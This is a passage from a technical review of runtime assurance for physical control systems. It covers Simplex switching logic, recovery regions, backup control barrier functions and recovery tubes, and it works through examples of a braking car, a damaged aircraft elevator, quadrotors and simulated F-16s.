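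On the physical robot, the combination was less robust than either controller alone. When the logic predicted ten control periods ahead, each single controller kept the robot within 0.94 metres of its path. With both controllers, the robot exceeded the limit three times and reached 1.11 metres. The violations happened when the logic switched directly to the faster controller. Predicting 15 periods ahead kept every deviation below 0.69 metres, but it also made the logic intervene earlier, which used part of the space gained from the second controller as extra margin.

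### What a wider range costs

A faster filter cancels more of the error, which leaves a larger switching region, but it also makes the aircraft less stable if commands reach the elevator late. The monitor compares the measured motion with the command the elevator is assumed to be carrying out. If the elevator is late, the monitor treats the difference as a model error and corrects for it. With a fast filter, these corrections can build into an oscillation.

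The table shows the trade-off for the aircraft with the monitor-based controller. The last column gives the longest delay between command and elevator at which the aircraft is still stable when the monitor does not account for the delay.

| Filter speed c (per second) | Region for the first physical failure | Region for the second physical failure | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | V ≤ 0.3 | None | 0.13 s |
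| 30 | V ≤ 0.7 | V ≤ 0.2 | 0.05 s |
| 100 | V ≤ 0.9 | V ≤ 0.6 | 0.015 s |

With the fixed-gain controller alone, the aircraft would tolerate a delay of about 1.5 seconds. Wang and colleagues used filter speeds of 100 and 120 in their simulations. Those speeds would be too fast for the aircraft in the earlier threshold example if this kind of delay took up its whole 0.02-second allowance.

A filter speed of 30 would be stable, and the first failure would then leave a region of V ≤ 0.66. The logic must also allow for the 0.02 seconds before the recovery controller takes effect. In that time, the worst elevator command and the worst model error together can raise V by 0.24. The logic should therefore switch at about V = 0.42, compared with 0.81 for the design that assumes its model is exact, which reduces the advanced controller's area by nearly half.

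Larger error bounds shrink the region further and can eliminate it. This happens in the table's first row, where κb/(1 − κL) for the second failure is about 3.6, more than the ellipse's shortest radius of 2.3. As with the earlier tolerance tests, failing this one doesn't mean the aircraft would crash.

Designers can also reduce ε by raising the feedback gain K, which makes the aircraft return to the ideal trajectory more quickly. Wang and colleagues warn that a high gain can make the ellipse long and thin. Because the margin is subtracted from the shortest radius, S can then be small or empty even if Φ covers a large area.

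A design can also avoid handling the whole range at once by dividing it and using only the part that currently applies. Mao and colleagues store a separate vehicle model for each road surface, so the L1 controller has to cancel only the difference between the actual road and the nearest stored model. Jäger and colleagues compute separate regions for different path curvatures, and the onboard logic combines only the regions for curvatures the robot could meet during the recovery.

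Both designs depend on knowing the conditions ahead. Mao and colleagues assume that the sensors identify the surface accurately. In one of their simulations, the truck lowers its target speed from 10 to 1 metre per second when it is still 7 metres from snow, which it could not do if it detected snow only by wheel slip. Jäger and colleagues estimate curvature by fitting a circle to nearby points on the path. Using many points smooths out noise but can hide a sharp bend, in which case the logic would use a region that is too large.

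### Conditions that still have to hold

A robust design assumes that the model's error stays within L|x| + b, rather than that the model is correct. Unless the system updates this bound from data during operation, engineers have to choose it before the failure happens. They can measure a worn brake or a shifted load in advance, but bounding the effect of damage nobody has seen is much harder. If the real error exceeds the bound, the guarantee no longer applies.

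The recovery controller makes the same assumptions as the monitor about the time between failures and about working sensors and actuators. If the elevator jams, the controller may estimate the resulting error perfectly and still have no way to cancel it.

Finally, the safety limits must stay the same. Wang and colleagues note that a serious physical failure would probably change them, and leave that case to future work. Suppose ice on the wing lowers the highest safe angle of attack from 4 degrees to 3. The angle can reach about 3.4 degrees inside Φ, so the recovery controller could keep the state within Φ, as proved, and still let the aircraft exceed the new limit.

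### Tests outside simulation

Hovakimyan describes flight tests of L1 adaptive control on a Learjet and an F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base. The Learjet can imitate aircraft that handle differently, and when engineers altered its dynamics, the L1 controller restored its handling to a safe and consistent level. This is good evidence that the method can deal with a changed aircraft in flight, with real sensors and actuators. But L1 was part of the normal flight controls in these tests, and nobody tested whether it could take over from a failed controller at the edge of a computed region.

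*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes F-16 flight tests of a different run-time assurance method. A system based on barrier functions supervised a human pilot and enforced limits on g-forces, altitude and position. It altered unsafe commands as little as possible instead of switching to a separate recovery controller.

The two approaches may be combined. *DeSimplex* (Hovakimyan, Wang and Wang, 2025) outlines a successor project for aircraft and ground vehicles, with L1-based control and verified versions of perception and planning on the verified side. The publications it lists cover individual components, and a paper on safety guarantees for the whole system was still in preparation in February 2025. Mao and colleagues tested their L1-based design only in simulation, and there appears to be no published flight or road test of a Simplex system that uses L1 control for recovery.

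## Checking the recovery trajectory during operation

Most of the designs described so far compute a recovery region in advance and store it on board. The computer can instead predict, at every control step, what would happen if the recovery controller took over next, and let the advanced controller continue only if the predicted recovery succeeds. It then checks one recovery at a time instead of relying on a proof about every state in a large region. Bak and colleagues' real-time reachability method does some of this checking during operation, but it still needs a stored ellipsoid.

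For the braking car, the prediction gives the same answer as the stored formula. At 20 metres per second and a gap of 35.3 metres, the computer simulates 0.1 seconds of cruising and then full braking, and the simulated car stops at the obstacle. On the wet road it still assumes a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, so the real car still crashes. But a prediction can use new information immediately. If a sensor reports a wet road while the gap is still above 52 metres, the computer can replace the 6 with a 4, and its next prediction will be right.

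### Plans that replace a verified controller

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, use prediction to avoid verifying the recovery controller at all. The recovery controller may even be wrong, because the switching logic checks each of its plans before relying on it. Every control step goes as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
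2. The recovery controller produces a plan, which is a list of commands that starts with the proposed one and then tries to bring the plant to safety.
3. The switching logic predicts the result of the plan with the plant model. If the plan is permanently safe, it replaces the stored plan. Otherwise the logic keeps the stored plan.
4. The logic sends the first command of the stored plan to the actuators and deletes it from the list. If only one command is left, the logic keeps it and repeats it at every later step.
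5. The plant moves to its next state.

A plan is *permanently safe* if, under any disturbance in the assumed range, the plant stays in the safe set while it follows the list and then repeats the last command forever. For the car, such a plan could be one period of the advanced controller's command followed by full braking, with the brakes held on after the car stops.

The safety proof is by induction. The system starts with a permanently safe plan. After the plant carries out the first command, the rest of the plan is permanently safe from the new state. The logic replaces a stored plan only with another permanently safe one, so every command that reaches the actuators comes from such a plan. The proof needs no assumptions about either controller. If the recovery controller crashes or the check takes too long, the logic continues with the plan it already has.

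Rejecting every new plan would also be safe, but the advanced controller would never act. A second theorem gives conditions under which the advanced controller keeps control at every step. Its commands must always leave some way to recover, the recovery controller must find a permanently safe plan whenever one exists, and the logic must accept every such plan. A poor recovery controller therefore reduces performance but not safety.

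The plant model still has to be accurate, because the induction assumes that the plant moves to a state the model allows. Suppose the car is 45 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second when it reaches a wet patch. The logic checked its stored braking plan for a dry road, but the car now needs 50 metres to stop, and no other plan would help. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that checking a plan requires an accurate model, but they don't consider this a heavy burden because conventional design methods need one too.

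### Robots and aircraft crossing a circle

In their first case study, simulated robots start evenly spaced on a circle with a radius of 10 units, and each tries to reach the opposite side. Both controllers search numerically for good commands over the next ten steps of 0.3 seconds. The team cut the search short to make the controllers produce unsafe commands. The logic accepts a plan if the robots stay at least 1.7 units apart while they follow it and their straight-line paths never cross afterwards.

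In a run with seven robots, the recovery controller produced a plan with crossing paths at step 11. The logic rejected it, and the stored plan took all the robots safely out of the circle. In a harder run with twelve robots, the logic rejected ten plans. Every robot reached its target, and no two came closer than 1.724 units.

The test for crossing paths can miss violations of the safety limit. If two robots travel on parallel paths one unit apart, their paths never cross, but if the one behind is faster, it will pass within one unit of the other. Calculating the closest approach of each pair would detect these cases.

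Another test measured how long the check takes when the model includes uncertainty, which requires the logic to predict sets of states instead of single paths. For seven robots, with 28 state variables in all, the check took about 1.5 milliseconds on a laptop with uncertain starting states, and about 2 milliseconds with a disturbance of up to 0.02 in every position and velocity component at every step.

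The predicted sets grow quickly because a fixed list of commands can't react to errors, and this is a bigger difficulty than speed. After twelve steps, these disturbances can move a robot 0.64 units along each axis, 0.24 directly and 0.40 through changes in its velocity. In the twelve-robot run, which had no disturbances, the robots cleared the limit by only 0.024. The plans also end with the robots coasting forever, so a lasting disturbance could eventually push any two of them together. To be permanently safe against such a disturbance, a plan has to end in a state that can be maintained despite it, such as a car being parked or a feedback controller keeping the plant near a stable resting point. Mehmood and colleagues suggest using a feedback controller this way for plants with no obvious safe ending.

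The other case study uses simulated F-16s, each with 16 state variables, that fly towards the centre of a circle. The recovery controller consists of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Analysts have mostly studied ACAS Xu in encounters between two aircraft. The logic required the aircraft to stay 1,500 feet apart, three times the standard limit for a near mid-air collision.

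With three aircraft, the networks alone let two pass within 175 feet of each other, while Black-Box Simplex kept all three at least 1,602 feet apart. With four, both systems were safe, but the networks alone kept the aircraft 5,342 feet apart and forced much wider detours than Black-Box Simplex, which let them come within 1,600 feet. With fifteen, the networks alone caused a collision, while Black-Box Simplex kept a separation of 1,500.5 feet and the aircraft formed a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had programmed.

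A clearance of half a foot is possible because the logic predicted each plan with the same equations that simulated the aircraft. For real aircraft, the useful margin is the 1,000 feet between the required separation and the collision limit. An assessor would need to know how far a real F-16 can stray from its predicted path during a plan.

The prediction also has to finish before the system chooses new commands, which it does every two seconds. The laptop simulated one F-16 about 55 times faster than real time, so predicting one minute of flight for fifteen aircraft, one after another, would take about 16 seconds. With a processor for each aircraft, it would take about 1.1 seconds.

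### Predictions that end in a proved set

*Backup control barrier functions* combine prediction with a region proved invariant in advance. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021) give a step-by-step tutorial in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*. The designers first find a *backup set*, which lies inside the safe set and is invariant under the recovery controller. It can be small, such as an ellipsoid around a resting point.

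During operation, the computer predicts the *backup flow* φ(τ, x), which is the state the plant model reaches after τ seconds under the recovery controller if it starts at x. Let h be zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it, and let h_b do the same for the backup set. The *implicit safe set* contains every state x that meets two conditions:

h(φ(τ, x)) ≥ 0 for every τ from 0 to T

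h_b(φ(T, x)) ≥ 0

The predicted recovery must therefore stay safe for the whole horizon T and end in the backup set. The states that meet this condition form a recovery region like the earlier ones, but the computer never stores the region's boundary and only tests whether the current state is inside it.

For the car, the backup set contains the states in which it has stopped in front of the obstacle. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car can stop from at most 12 metres per second within a 2-second horizon, so the implicit safe set excludes all higher speeds. Stopping from 20 metres per second requires a horizon of at least 3.3 seconds. As *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) explains, a zero horizon gives only the backup set itself, and a longer one enlarges the implicit safe set.

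The choice of backup set and recovery controller also affects its size. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) presents a way to compute a larger backup set together with its controller. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) uses portions of backup trajectories to enlarge the set during operation.

This method usually adjusts the advanced controller's command instead of switching controllers. It picks the nearest command that keeps h from falling too fast anywhere along the predicted recovery. A common rule lets h fall at a rate of at most αh, so the limit tightens as h approaches zero. When the car cruises at 20 metres per second, its spare distance after a full stop falls by 20 metres every second. With α = 10 per second, the filter starts to slow the car when 2 metres are left, the same margin as in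 the earlier threshold. With α = 1 per second, it starts at 20 metres and slows the car more gently.

The computer checks the predicted path only at intervals. If the checks are 0.1 seconds apart and the car is moving at 20 metres per second, the gap can be about a metre smaller between checks than at the nearest check, so the designers add a margin for this too.

### How fast prediction errors grow

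All this assumes that the predicted recovery matches the real one. van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues (2024), in *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, allow for a model error of at most d in the state's rate of change. The error pushes the real path away from the predicted one, and the separation itself can make them move apart faster. Suppose that under the recovery controller, the rates of change at two states differ by at most L times the distance between the states. L is a *Lipschitz constant*. The separation w then grows at a rate of at most Lw + d. Starting from zero, after T seconds it is at most

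d(e^(LT) − 1)/L

With L = 1 per second and d = 0.1, the bound is 0.64 after 2 seconds and 5.4 after 4 seconds, so doubling the horizon makes the bound more than eight times larger.

The braking car has L = 1 because the rate at which the gap closes depends on speed, and nothing else in the model depends on the state. If the car's brakes are 0.1 metres per second squared weaker than the model assumes, we can calculate the actual error and compare it with the bound. The table combines the error in the gap, in metres, and the error in speed, in metres per second, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. Its last column is for a different kind of recovery controller, which makes neighbouring trajectories converge.

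| Horizon | General bound | Actual error for the car | Bound if paths converge at a rate of 1 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 2 s | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 4 s | 5.4 | 0.89 | 0.10 |

The disturbance-robust method tightens both conditions on the predicted recovery. At each moment, the path must clear every safety limit by at least the effect that prediction error could have then, and it must end inside the backup set by a similar margin. The command must also meet its conditions under the worst possible error acting on the plant now.

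A longer horizon does not always help now, because the margin may grow faster than the region. Suppose the car's brakes deliver between 4 and 8 metres per second squared and the model uses 6, so d = 2. In T seconds, braking lowers the predicted speed by 6T, but that speed must end at least 2(e^T − 1) below zero. The calculation has the predicted car roll backwards after it stops. An example by van Wijk and colleagues uses equations of the same form. The highest permitted starting speed is 6T − 2(e^T − 1), which peaks at 2.6 metres per second with a horizon of 1.1 seconds. With a 2-second horizon, the car may not approach the obstacle at any speed.

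The region is small because the general bound is loose, not because the brakes are poor. The bound assumes that any separation between the paths makes them diverge as fast as possible. Over T seconds, an error of 2 metres per second squared can change the car's speed by at most 2T metres per second and its position by at most T² metres. With these bounds, a 5-second horizon allows a speed of 20 metres per second and the braking distance is 50 metres, the same as in the design that assumed braking of 4 metres per second squared. An assessor should check which error bound the designers used before attributing a small region to the plant.

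Feedback can also limit the separation. If the recovery controller brings neighbouring paths together at a rate k, the separation is at most d(1 − e^(−kT))/k, which never exceeds d/k for any horizon T. Full braking does not bring paths together, because it slows a fast car and a slow car at the same rate.

van Wijk and colleagues use the converging bound for a simulated spacecraft that must not rotate faster than 1 radian per second, with disturbances of up to 0.1 radians per second squared. The standard method exceeded the limit several times, while the disturbance-robust one kept within it.

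This guarantee depends on d being the largest possible error and on the recovery controller keeping the plant in the backup set under every error up to d. For the spacecraft, the backup set contains all rotations with energy up to 2 joules. By their formula, any feedback gain above 0.27 per second is enough to keep the spacecraft in that set. The required gain rises in proportion to d, but the available torque is limited.

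Sometimes no command meets the tightened conditions. The recovery controller can then take over until one does, because these conditions cover only some of the states from which it can recover.

### Learning the error and adapting the prediction

Allowing for the worst error at all times wastes performance if the actual error is small. van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, estimate the error during operation and include the estimate in the predicted recovery. One of their estimators is a filter like the RSimplex monitor. If the error never exceeds d and never changes faster than v, a filter of speed λ estimates it after t seconds to within

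d·e^(−λt) + (v/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))

Suppose d is 2 metres per second squared, v is 0.5 per second and λ is 10 per second. After one second, the estimate is accurate to about 0.05. The computer can't measure future errors, so it keeps the estimate constant throughout the predicted recovery. Since the error could change by 1.5 during a three-second stop, the margin has to cover that change as well.

This works for errors that change slowly, such as the effect of a steady wind, but not for the error caused by weak brakes, which is zero while the car cruises and jumps to 2 when the car brakes. If the brakes take 0.1 seconds to act, v has to be at least 2/0.1 = 20 per second. The formula then gives an accuracy of 20/10 = 2, which is no better than the limit the designers started with.

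*Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) can represent such a fault because it describes model error with unknown parameters, some of which multiply the command. For the car, the parameter would be the deceleration at full braking. The designers give each parameter a lower and an upper limit, here 4 and 8. An estimator supplies a current estimate of the parameter and a guaranteed bound on the estimate's error. At the start, these could be 6 and 2.

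At each step, the computer predicts the recovery path from the estimated parameters and calculates how far the real path could be from it. It tightens the safety conditions to match, then searches for the command closest to the advanced controller's that meets them for every parameter value still possible. This search is harder than before because the effect of an unknown parameter now depends on the chosen command. A standard result from linear programming turns the worst case into a set of simple constraints, so the computer can still solve the problem quickly.

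While the car cruises, the estimator gets no information about its brakes, so the error bound stays at 2. The method remains safe because it still allows for braking as weak as 4. If the driver brakes and the estimated range narrows to, say, 5.8 to 6.2, the car may approach obstacles more closely. However, the theorem assumes that the parameters are constant. If the estimator has narrowed the range on dry asphalt, a wet patch can put the true value outside it.

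The recovery controller must also keep the plant in the backup set for every parameter value within the original limits, not just for the estimate. Daş and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated quadrotor that must place a payload near a wall while staying above a minimum height. Its recovery controller applies full thrust and tilts the vehicle away from the wall, and the backup set includes only states in which the vehicle is not descending. Full thrust must therefore support the heaviest vehicle that the limits allow, which requires knowing the maximum payload before the flight.

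The simulated vehicle was about 59 per cent heavier than its model, and five other parameters were wrong too. With the advanced controller alone, the vehicle flew into the unsafe region. The standard backup method intervened too late, and the vehicle dropped below its minimum height. The adaptive method kept it safe without exceeding its thrust limits, and the predicted recoveries came to match the true ones as the parameter estimates improved.

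At the start of a flight, when the estimator's uncertainty is greatest, the tightened conditions may exclude every state. Daş and colleagues suggest a shorter horizon or narrower parameter limits. Narrower limits are safe only if the designers have evidence for them.

Sensor errors complicate the prediction further, because the computer predicts the path from the wrong state and the recovery controller acts on false readings. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) handles this by keeping an envelope around the estimated path safe. It assumes that the measurement noise has a known limit and that the plant model is exact. The two disturbance methods by van Wijk's teams allow for model error but assume that the state is known exactly. Real plants have both model and sensor errors, so neither guarantee applies to them unchanged.

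### Recovery tubes

Berrueta and colleagues check whether recovery is possible by having the onboard computer calculate only the distance from the current state to a reference path, without simulating the recovery. They choose this path in advance for the recovery controller to follow, and prove that the controller brings neighbouring paths together at a rate of at least γ, a property called *contraction*. The *recovery tube* contains every state within a distance r of the reference path, and the whole tube must lie in the safe set.

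If L₀ is that distance at the switch and the model error can increase it at a speed of at most d, then t seconds later it is at most

e^(−γt)L₀ + (d/γ)(1 − e^(−γt))

The first term is the shrinking effect of the initial distance, and the second is the converging error bound from above. The remaining model assumption is the earlier condition d ≤ γr, which requires the recovery equations to be accurate to within γr everywhere in the tube.

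The computer also predicts where the advanced controller will take the plant, to choose a good moment to switch before the plant leaves the tube. Safety does not depend on this second prediction being right, because the computer measures the actual distance at every check and switches if the plant could leave the tube before the next check.

In an example with two state variables, Berrueta and colleagues could calculate exactly which states were recoverable. Their tube covered 82.9 per cent of the recoverable area. It was 31.7 per cent larger than the set from a backup control barrier function with a horizon of 1.25 seconds, but a horizon of about 2.3 seconds would have made the two equal in size. The tube's main advantages are therefore its simple test and known rate of recovery, not its size.

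They then compared three methods on a simulated quadrotor flying past an obstacle of uncertain size. The obstacle's half-widths were between 0.66 and 0.80 metres, but the fast plan assumed a ball with a radius of 0.30 metres. The recovery controller followed a slower path that cleared the full 0.80 metres.

| Method | Safe arrivals | Average time | Smallest clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard control barrier function | 0 of 20 | – | – |
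| Backup control barrier function | 20 of 20 | 6.72 s | 0.23 m |
| Recovery tube | 20 of 20 | 5.21 s | 0.15 m |

The standard method failed because it had to avoid only the 0.30-metre ball, so its failure reflects a wrong safe set, not a weakness in how it handles the dynamics. The comparison between the other two methods is fairer because both used the same recovery controller and the correct obstacle limit. The backup method kept mixing the two controllers' commands, while the tube method flew the fast plan unchanged until it switched. In seven of the tube method's flights, the quadrotor reached the edge of the tube before the planned switch, and switching immediately was still in time.

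The gusts in this test were stronger than the theorem allows, so the theorem did not guarantee these recoveries. The proved contraction rate was also low, at 0.14 per second, so a deviation might take five seconds to halve, which is almost as long as the whole flight.

In the racing-car test mentioned earlier, a full-size IndyNXT car drove on a wet track at up to 20 metres per second. The advanced controller followed an aggressive line and the recovery controller a cautious one. If the car was not drifting sideways, the tube allowed it to be up to 1.41 metres from the cautious line. If it was exactly on the line, it could drift sideways at up to 0.82 metres per second. Both controllers already predicted their paths five seconds ahead, about ten times a second, and the monitor used these predictions.

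In 30 minutes, the system carried out eight recoveries. In one of them, it predicted that a safe handover would stop being possible in 1.68 seconds and scheduled the switch for 0.75 seconds, leaving a margin of 0.93 seconds. The car's distance from the line and its sideways speed peaked below 0.5 metres and 0.5 metres per second. The total error, which is the sum of the distance and speed values, had a median of 0.38 before the eight switches and 0.04 after the recoveries.

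Few other tests of a recovery guarantee have used a full-size vehicle with poor grip. But in the recovery described above, the car's recovery energy (half the square of the distance used in the proof) was at most half the limit, so the car was not at the edge of its tube. The monitor also used simplified formulas, and the guarantee assumes that the recovery controller contracts at the required rate on a wet track. Eight successes support that assumption but don't prove it for a slipperier corner. The theorem covers only the switch to the recovery controller, so the car's returns to the aggressive line would need a separate proof.

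## Deciding what to do after the model is rejected

When a monitor raises an alarm about the plant model, the system usually hands control to the recovery controller. This makes little sense if the recovery controller's proof relies on the model that has just failed. RSimplex avoids this problem because its alarm triggers at smaller model errors than its recovery proof allows. For the aircraft, the alarm triggers when the model error reaches about 0.33|x| + 0.49 degrees of elevator, while a recovery controller designed for the first physical failure tolerates errors up to 0.6|x| + 0.9 degrees. If the error is between these limits, the normal model is ruled out but the recovery proof still holds.

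The proof no longer applies beyond the second limit, yet the switching logic of Wang and colleagues responds the same way to errors of 1 degree and 20 degrees. Designers can add a second alarm threshold by passing the larger bound through the monitor's filter, as they did with the normal bound. A residual above this threshold proves that the error has exceeded the recovery bound, but a residual below it does not prove that the error is within the bound, because some errors leave little or no residual.

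### A decision table

After an alarm, the logic must check whether the error lies within the bounds that the recovery proof allows and whether the state is inside the region for those bounds. The region has to match the bounds. At 20 metres per second and a gap of 45 metres, the car is inside the region for braking at 6 metres per second squared, but outside the region for braking at 4, which requires a gap of at least 50 metres.

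| Error within the proved bounds? | State inside the region for those bounds? | Response | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Switch now, or let the advanced controller continue as far as the threshold | Proof, if the bounds hold until the recovery ends |
| Yes | No | Use another recovery controller whose region contains the state. If there is none, start the recovery at once and alert a human | Proof for the other controller, otherwise judgement |
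| No | Yes | Use a smaller region or another controller whose proof covers the new error. If there is none, follow the last row | Proof for the replacement, otherwise judgement |
| No | No | Use another controller only if its proof covers both the error and the state. Otherwise declare that no guarantee remains, alert a human, and take the action that does best across the plausible plants | Usually judgement |

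If the logic can't answer a question, it should treat the answer as no.

### Switching at once or waiting

In the first row, the RSimplex theorem guarantees that the aircraft stays safe after a switch, whether the switch is immediate or happens later while the state is still inside the set S. An advanced controller that is adapting to the damage can therefore stay in control until the state reaches the threshold, provided that the threshold allows for the larger error during the switching delay. Wang and colleagues point out that the aircraft takes much longer to settle after a late switch. An early switch also leaves more room if a second failure follows. When both options are safe, choosing between them is a matter of engineering judgement.

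If the error is outside the bounds, keeping the advanced controller means relying on unverified software. That may still be the better choice if the software has adapted to the damage and the recovery controller can't control the damaged plant. The logic could simulate both controllers on a re-estimated model and keep the advanced one only if it does clearly better, but the comparison would be only as accurate as the new estimate. RSimplex always switches to the recovery controller instead.

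### Shrinking the region

A model can be wrong in only part of the state space. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) uses a safety function that is zero at the edge of the recovery region and positive inside it. Each value defines a contour that encloses a smaller region. The paper proves that if the true error lies within the assumed bounds everywhere on one contour, the recovery controller can keep the plant inside that contour, however wrong the model is elsewhere. The plant can escape only by crossing the contour, where the error is within the assumed bounds.

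Their logic estimates the error at unvisited states from measurements at nearby ones, then calculates the probability that a trustworthy contour exists between the current state and the edge. It lets the learning controller act only while this probability is above a chosen limit. The calculation checks sample points on each contour, so it approximates the condition in the theorem. In a flight test, a small quadrotor was learning to fly up and down near the ground when the team turned on a fan that the model did not include. The quadrotor retreated from the disturbed air when the check was used, but without the check the same disturbance could drive it into the ground, even with a safety controller supervising.

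Shrinking is usually temporary. Fisac and colleagues say that recomputing the full region takes seconds or minutes, and sometimes has to be done offline. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) describes the contracted region as overly conservative, but useful as a place for the system to stay during the recomputation.

Shrinking the region doesn't help much in either of the worked examples. On the wet road, the car's spare distance h = d − v²/12 falls at v/3 metres per second during full braking. This happens on every contour of h, so no region bounded by one will keep the car inside unless the car has already stopped. The car needs a region of a different shape, d ≥ v²/8. For the aircraft under fixed-gain control, shrinking can make things worse. The full ellipse tolerates an elevator error of at least 0.73 degrees everywhere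 on its edge, so a constant error of 0.5 degrees is acceptable. If the designers halve the ellipse in every direction, the smallest tolerance on the edge falls to 0.36 degrees and the proof fails. Shrinking this ellipse helps only against errors that grow faster than the distance from steady flight, such as those caused by an approaching stall.

### Choosing another recovery controller

A different recovery controller helps only if its proof covers the changed plant. The three controllers that Wang and colleagues give the aircraft have different regions but the same error bounds, so they can recover it in the situation in the second row of the table, but not the one in the third.

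If none of their stored road surfaces fits, Mao and colleagues switch the recovery controller to a model learned from the most recent sensor data. Until that model is ready, they leave the command unchanged, because they consider a command calculated from the wrong model unreliable. Learning runs in parallel with both controllers to keep this wait short. They cite a theorem that gives the number of samples needed for a chosen accuracy and confidence, but using it requires known limits on the noise and the plant's dynamics.

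The command must also stay constant while the samples come in. If the car cruises at 20 metres per second during a one-second learning period, its gap shrinks by 20 metres. It also cannot estimate the effect of its brakes, because the formula divides by the held command, which is zero. Holding full braking avoids both problems.

In *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024), the recovery controller also computes a new policy and a patch for the safety region from live sensor data. The controller's physical model still has an unknown mismatch with the real plant, so the patch needs an error bound too.

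Preparing for the alarm in advance is often easier. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) does this for perception failures. During normal operation, the controller may choose only commands that leave a fallback plan able to reach a recovery set if the monitor declares the perception system unreliable. The 52-metre threshold from the earlier design serves the same purpose for the braking car.

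### Acting without a guarantee

When no proof covers the situation, the logic still has to send a command. If one action is at least as good as the others for every plant that might explain the alarm, the system can take that action without knowing which plant it has.

Alerting a human is worthwhile, but people take time to respond. If a driver needs two seconds to take over, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 40 metres before the driver has control. Fisac and colleagues warn that handing control to pilots is notoriously likely to cause accidents. The system should therefore start its best available action without waiting for the human, and let the human override it.

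### Testing the table on the braking car

Suppose the designers have proved that recovery works for braking between 4 and 8 metres per second squared, with a threshold of 52 metres at a speed of 20 metres per second. A brake test then sets off the alarm.

If the test shows braking of 4.5 metres per second squared and the gap is 70 metres, the error is within the bounds and the state is inside the region. The car needs 46.4 metres to stop, including the delay, so the advanced controller can safely continue until the gap shrinks to 52 metres. If an obstacle first comes into view at 45 metres, the error is still within the bounds but the state is outside the region. Braking at once cannot prevent a collision, but it reduces the impact speed to 3.6 metres per second.

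The third row of the table is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose the test shows braking of only 3 metres per second squared and the gap is 70 metres. The car needs 68.7 metres to stop, although it looks safe because it is still 18 metres from its threshold. If it brakes immediately, it stops 1.3 metres from the obstacle, and if it waits for the threshold, it hits the obstacle at 10 metres per second. With the same brakes and a gap of 45 metres, it hits at 11.9 metres per second even if it brakes immediately.

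Full braking is the right response in the last three cases because, in this model, no other command slows the car sooner. The recovery controller is therefore worth using even after its proof has failed. This argument ignores steering and following traffic, either of which could make another action better.

### Testing it on a damaged elevator

For the aircraft, the answer depends on the kind of damage. The proof for the fixed-gain recovery controller covers an elevator with 60 to 100 per cent of its normal effect. If damage leaves the elevator with 70 per cent and V is 0.5, both answers are yes.

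At 40 per cent, the error is outside the bounds and V can rise at some states in the ellipse. Switching is still a reasonable choice, because this aircraft is stable without elevator input. According to the model, even if the elevator were centred and had no effect, the angle of attack would reach only about 3.5 degrees from anywhere in the ellipse, below the 4-degree limit. The designers could probably prove a wider range with a different Lyapunov function.

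A jam is much more serious. Suppose the elevator sticks 3 degrees in the nose-up direction during steady flight. The state starts at the centre of the recovery region, but the angle of attack passes the 4-degree limit after 1.6 seconds and continues towards about 10 degrees, whatever either controller commands. Any nose-up jam of more than 1.2 degrees eventually exceeds the limit.

The table gives the wrong answer when the elevator is stuck if the logic uses only the size of the error. A recovery controller designed for the second physical failure allows errors of 2|x| + 4 degrees, so a 3-degree discrepancy appears to be within bounds. After the switch, this controller commands the elevator to cancel the discrepancy, but the elevator doesn't move. The estimated error grows, and with a filter speed of 100 the command reaches a 10-degree stop in about 0.03 seconds. The RSimplex proof excludes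 actuator failures for this reason. Before answering the first question, the logic should compare the commanded elevator position with a measured one, as actuator monitors do. If they disagree, the aircraft needs another control surface, engine thrust or a pilot who can use them.

### Rules for returning control

Phan, Grosu and colleagues note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) that early Simplex designs kept the advanced controller disabled until someone re-enabled it by hand. They propose two rules for re-enabling it automatically when it is a neural network.

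One rule simulates the neural network and the plant model together for a set number of steps, and returns control if the forward switching condition never becomes true. They use it for an inverted pendulum and an artificial pancreas. The other rule returns control when the state is far enough from the switching boundary. (The printed formula uses the largest distance to any switching state. It should use the smallest, or a single distant switching state would be enough to satisfy it.)

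The distance rule has been applied to a small simulated rover that must stay 0.2 metres from obstacles. The rover has a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared, so it needs at most 0.2 metres to stop. The rule adds the clearance, the stopping distance, 0.01 metres for gaps between sensors, and the 0.4 metres the rover can cover in five control periods. Control therefore returns to the advanced controller when the nearest obstacle is 0.81 metres away. At top speed, the forward switch to the recovery controller happens no closer than 0.41 metres from the obstacle.

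Phan and colleagues say that the choice of return rule "does not affect safety", because the forward rule still checks every command. That is true if the plant follows the model. If the rover's brakes have half their assumed strength, it needs 0.4 metres to stop from top speed. The rover can end up a centimetre from an obstacle even though both rules work as designed. Phan and colleagues leave differences between the model and the real plant to future work.

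Their system also retrains the neural network while the recovery controller is in charge. After about 71,000 updates, 8 of 1,000 rover test runs triggered the forward switch, down from 100, and 970 reached the target, up from 865. But each training sample contains a next state that the plant model predicts for the network's proposed command, so after an alarm, the system would be training the network on predictions from the rejected model.

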